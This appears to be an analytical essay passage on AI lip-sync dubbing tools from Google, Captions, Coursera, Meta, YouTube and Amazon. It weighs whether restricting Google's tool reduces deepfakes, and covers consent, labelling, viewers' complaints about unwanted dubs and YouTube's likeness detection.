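In May 2023 Slator quoted a Twitter user who thought the technology was "going to be available everywhere anyway". If that is right, a forger who can't use Google's tool will use another, and the restriction mostly affects people such as lecturers who want a Spanish version of a course.

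Yang and colleagues had made a similar argument about their own research in 2020. They wrote that people could already make deepfake videos and that their work "does not increase the ability of malicious actors" to do so. They had some grounds for this, since other researchers had already published work on dubbing English videos into Hindi with altered lip movements.

But the same paper reports that their system beat three earlier methods "by a wide margin". On a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better, it scored 78.5 and the best of the three scored 115.7. Better images would help forgers too. Yang and colleagues also argued that misuse was unlikely partly because they had not released the lip-sync software, which would be an odd reason if releasing it would not have helped forgers. I read the two claims together as a weaker one, that the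 research did not make deepfakes possible but a released tool could have made good ones easier to produce.

Another problem with the objection is that availability is a matter of degree. Research code is useful mainly to people who can install and run it. A phone app reaches many more people, and a button inside YouTube would reach nearly everyone who posts videos. Someone who might make a cruel video of a classmate in two minutes probably wouldn't spend a weekend setting up software to do it. So a company of Google's size can affect how many fakes people make, even if it can't make them impossible.

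Google's restraint may also have influenced what people expect from such tools. If Google had released lip sync with no consent rule and no label, smaller companies would have had an easy excuse to skip both. Such an influence is plausible but hard to test, because a startup that labels its videos may have other reasons for doing so.

### Other companies' tools

The 2023 app was Lipdub, from the New York startup Captions. According to Axios' *Startup's AI app dubs videos in different languages*, it could dub up to a minute of video into any of 28 languages within a few minutes. It didn't have to be trained on each speaker, whereas Google's 2022 research system used a personalized model for each face.

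The reporter who tried the app for Axios' *Prompt* found the voice similar to their own but not identical. Fluent Spanish and French speakers called the translations impressive but imperfect, and the app sometimes cut off the end of a clip. The reporter considered the result a kind of deepfake but saw little risk of fraud, because the app only translated what the person had said. But the reporter expected "less scrupulous players" to offer similar technology for worse purposes.

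Coursera, which sells online courses, came closest to what Manyika had shown on stage. At a press conference in March 2024, it played a clip of a lecturer with altered lips, but said it needed more time to commercialize the technology (The Korea Times, 2024). It launched AI-dubbed courses in Spanish, French, Brazilian Portuguese and German on 14 April 2025. The first release covered more than 100 courses, with voice cloning and lip sync from the company HeyGen, and Coursera later planned to reach nearly 1,000. *Duke Pilots AI Dubbing in Coursera Specializations* (Tyrone, 2025) reports that Duke University joined with two series of courses.

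In its launch post, Coursera said that learners complete translated courses at higher rates, and nearly 25% faster, than courses offered only in the original language. These figures are more specific than Manyika's "promising results", but they are not evidence that lip sync helps, because they were published the day the dubbed courses launched and so must come mostly from Coursera's earlier text translations. The translated courses may also have been more popular or easier to begin with.

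Meta brought lip-synced dubbing to social media on 19 August 2025, when it launched translations for reels, its short videos, between English and Spanish only (Meta, 2025). By July 2026, it supported 14 languages on Instagram. Creators decide whether to turn on lip sync and whether to review a translation before it is published.

Amazon's version, introduced in September 2026, keeps human voice actors and changes only the picture. Amazon started with the English dub of *Maxton Hall*, a German series that is Prime Video's most-watched international original. The technology site Stuff found the lip sync "surprisingly accurate" but thought attentive viewers would notice something uncanny around the mouths.

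| Tool | Who can use it | Whose face it alters | How viewers are told | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipdub | Anyone with the iPhone app | One person, filmed alone | Captions marks the video as AI-generated | Axios |
| Coursera | Coursera and its course partners | Instructors | Coursera advertises the courses as AI-dubbed; learners can switch languages | Coursera; Tyrone |
| Meta's reels | Facebook creators with at least 1,000 followers; public Instagram accounts where Meta AI operates | People speaking in the reel (up to two on Facebook) | "Translated with Meta AI" label | Meta; Meta |
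| Prime Video | Amazon | Actors in the series | A separate version with "Lip Sync for English Dub" in its title | Stuff |

These tools confirm the Twitter user's prediction about dubbing, but they are weaker evidence about forgery. All four start from something the speaker or actor said, and none is built to make a stranger appear to say an invented script. HeyGen's avatars can say anything a user types, although in 2023 the company required a video of the person giving consent. LatentSync, the openly available program from 2024, is better evidence for the objection because the person running it chooses the audio.

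Consent is the least clear part. Neither Coursera nor Amazon said in its announcement whether the instructors or actors had agreed to the changes, though their contracts may cover it. Two years earlier, Amazon's researchers had left speakers' faces unaltered, partly because of concerns about consent. Meta's instructions for creators include no step for asking a second speaker's permission.

### From Aloud to YouTube

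Google had released a dubbing tool before it showed Universal Translator. *Overcoming the language barrier in videos with Aloud* (Kottahachchi and Abeysinghe, 2022) introduced Aloud, a free tool from Area 120, Google's in-house incubator. Aloud dubbed videos into Spanish and Portuguese and left the picture unchanged. A creator supplied the video and either provided subtitles or checked a transcript that Aloud produced.

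Aloud required creators to state in the description, a pinned comment or the credits that the dub was synthetic, and to refer viewers to the original. Google published nothing that specific about Universal Translator.

*Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube began testing Aloud with hundreds of creators in June 2023 and promised them voices closer to their own and, eventually, lip sync. A month earlier, Manyika had said that lip-synced dubbing was for authorized partners. So at least one part of Google already expected to offer lip sync much more widely.

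Audio dubbing grew quickly. YouTube formally launched auto dubbing in December 2024 for channels focused on knowledge and information. In December 2025, an average of more than 6 million viewers a day watched at least 10 minutes of auto-dubbed video. In February 2026, YouTube announced in *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* that the feature was open to everyone, in 27 languages. In eight of them, Expressive Speech carries over some of the speaker's emotion and energy.

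That figure comes from YouTube and measures exposure better than demand, because YouTube often picks the audio track for the viewer. Watch time is more informative. Buddhika Kottahachchi, who co-founded Aloud and now leads auto dubbing, said in an interview that PPC Land (2026) summarized that people watch the dubbed version of a video for about 75% as long, on average, as others watch the original. Evidently, many viewers find the dubs good enough to keep watching.

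Lip sync took much longer. YouTube (2025) announced it at its Made on YouTube event in September 2025, more than two years after the promise to creators. A month later, Android Authority's *After auto-dubbing, YouTube is toying with automatic lip-syncs* (2025) reported that it would start with five languages, could not process 4K video and might cost extra. It was still a pilot in May 2026. The latest check, kalyan's *How YouTube auto dubbing works, and its limits*, comes from a company that sells competing software. It reported that, according to YouTube's help pages, lip sync was still limited to selected channels in November 2026.

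Caution may explain part of this delay, but the limits on resolution and language and the possible fee suggest that quality and cost also mattered. YouTube has not given a reason. Its February and May 2026 posts on auto dubbing do not mention Universal Translator, and similar functions alone do not establish that auto dubbing is its successor.

The labels are also less complete than YouTube first planned. Android Authority reported that YouTube intended to add a disclosure and an invisible fingerprint similar to SynthID, in case other channels reposted lip-synced videos. YouTube's help page for creators, *Use automatic dubbing*, describes an "auto-dubbed" note in the video description but no separate label or watermark for altered lips. Viewers who read the note learn that the voice is synthetic but may still assume the picture is real.

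### Dubs that viewers did not ask for

The warnings in 2023 were that people would use dubbing to deceive, but many of the complaints about YouTube are about dubs that were not meant to deceive and that viewers did not want.

*Here's Why You Might Be Hearing AI Voice-Overs On YouTube* (Corbett, 2026) described frustration in non-English-speaking countries, especially among people who understand English well and prefer the original. Many found the translations poor and the voices unconvincing. PPC Land quoted viewers who also complained that dubbing degraded the background sound.

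TechSpot's *YouTube introduces AI lip-syncing to auto-dubbed videos* reported that in 2025 viewers who didn't want dubs had to change the audio track on every video, and that some installed browser extensions to block them. YouTube has since let viewers list the languages they want to hear in the original. That helps a German who speaks English, but YouTube still defaults to dubs for languages not on the list, and it had no full opt-out in November 2026.

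Lip sync could make this problem worse, because viewers who no longer notice the dub have no reason to look for the original track. Access limits like those on Universal Translator would not solve the problem, because the creator has permission and nobody is trying to fool anyone. The useful safeguards are a visible label and a setting that lets the viewer refuse the dub.

### Searching for altered faces

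YouTube has also built a tool that scans uploaded videos for fakes. Because it can catch fakes made with any software, it is a better answer than restricting Google's own software to the objection that similar dubbing tools are available elsewhere.

YouTube calls the tool likeness detection. A person enrolls with a government ID and a short selfie video, and YouTube then scans each new upload once for that person's face. If the scan finds a possible match, the person can review the video and ask YouTube to remove it. YouTube does not always agree, since it allows parody and satire. The tool also sometimes flags real footage, which the privacy rules do not cover.

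In September 2025, YouTube extended its likeness detection tool to all members of its Partner Program, who can earn money from their videos, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). Politicians and journalists got access in March 2026. Stout's *Made on YouTube 2026* reported that the tool was open to all adults by October, with detection of speaking voices due later in the year. Until then, the tool can't detect a fake from a cloned voice alone, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*.

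So far, creators have asked YouTube to remove relatively few of the videos its detection tool found, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). This could mean that harmful fakes of creators are rare on YouTube. But the tool may also miss many of them, and the count leaves out people who never enrolled and fakes on other sites. Another drawback is that people must give YouTube their ID and a face scan to find out whether someone has misused their face.

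### What can cases of misuse show?

In February 2025, MediaPost, a trade publication for advertisers, found an AI-generated advertisement featuring Tom Hanks running on YouTube. MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* does not identify the tool used to make it. Restricting Universal Translator therefore did not keep such material off Google's own platform, but this case is little evidence of whether the restriction reduced the amount.

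The number of malicious lip-synced videos in circulation doesn't show how many Google prevented by restricting its tool. Suppose 1,000 people would each have made one if Google had offered a free tool to everyone. With Google's tool restricted, 900 of them use another tool and 100 give up, so the restriction prevents 100 fakes and the public sees 900. If only 900 people had ever wanted to make such a video, and all of them had found another tool, the public would still see 900 fakes, but the restriction would have prevented none.

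Counting fakes and identifying the software used to make them can't show whether Google's limits prevented fakes or only led forgers to use other tools. If every known fake came from another company's tool, the limits might have failed completely, with every forger switching tools, or the limits might have prevented many other fakes. A lack of fakes made with Universal Translator would be just as ambiguous, because few people could use it.

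Researchers would have better evidence if YouTube opened lip sync to every channel. They could then compare complaints about altered faces before and after the change, ideally in languages that got the feature at different times. They would also need to account for the expansion of likeness detection, because a better detector would raise the number of complaints even if the number of fakes stayed the same.
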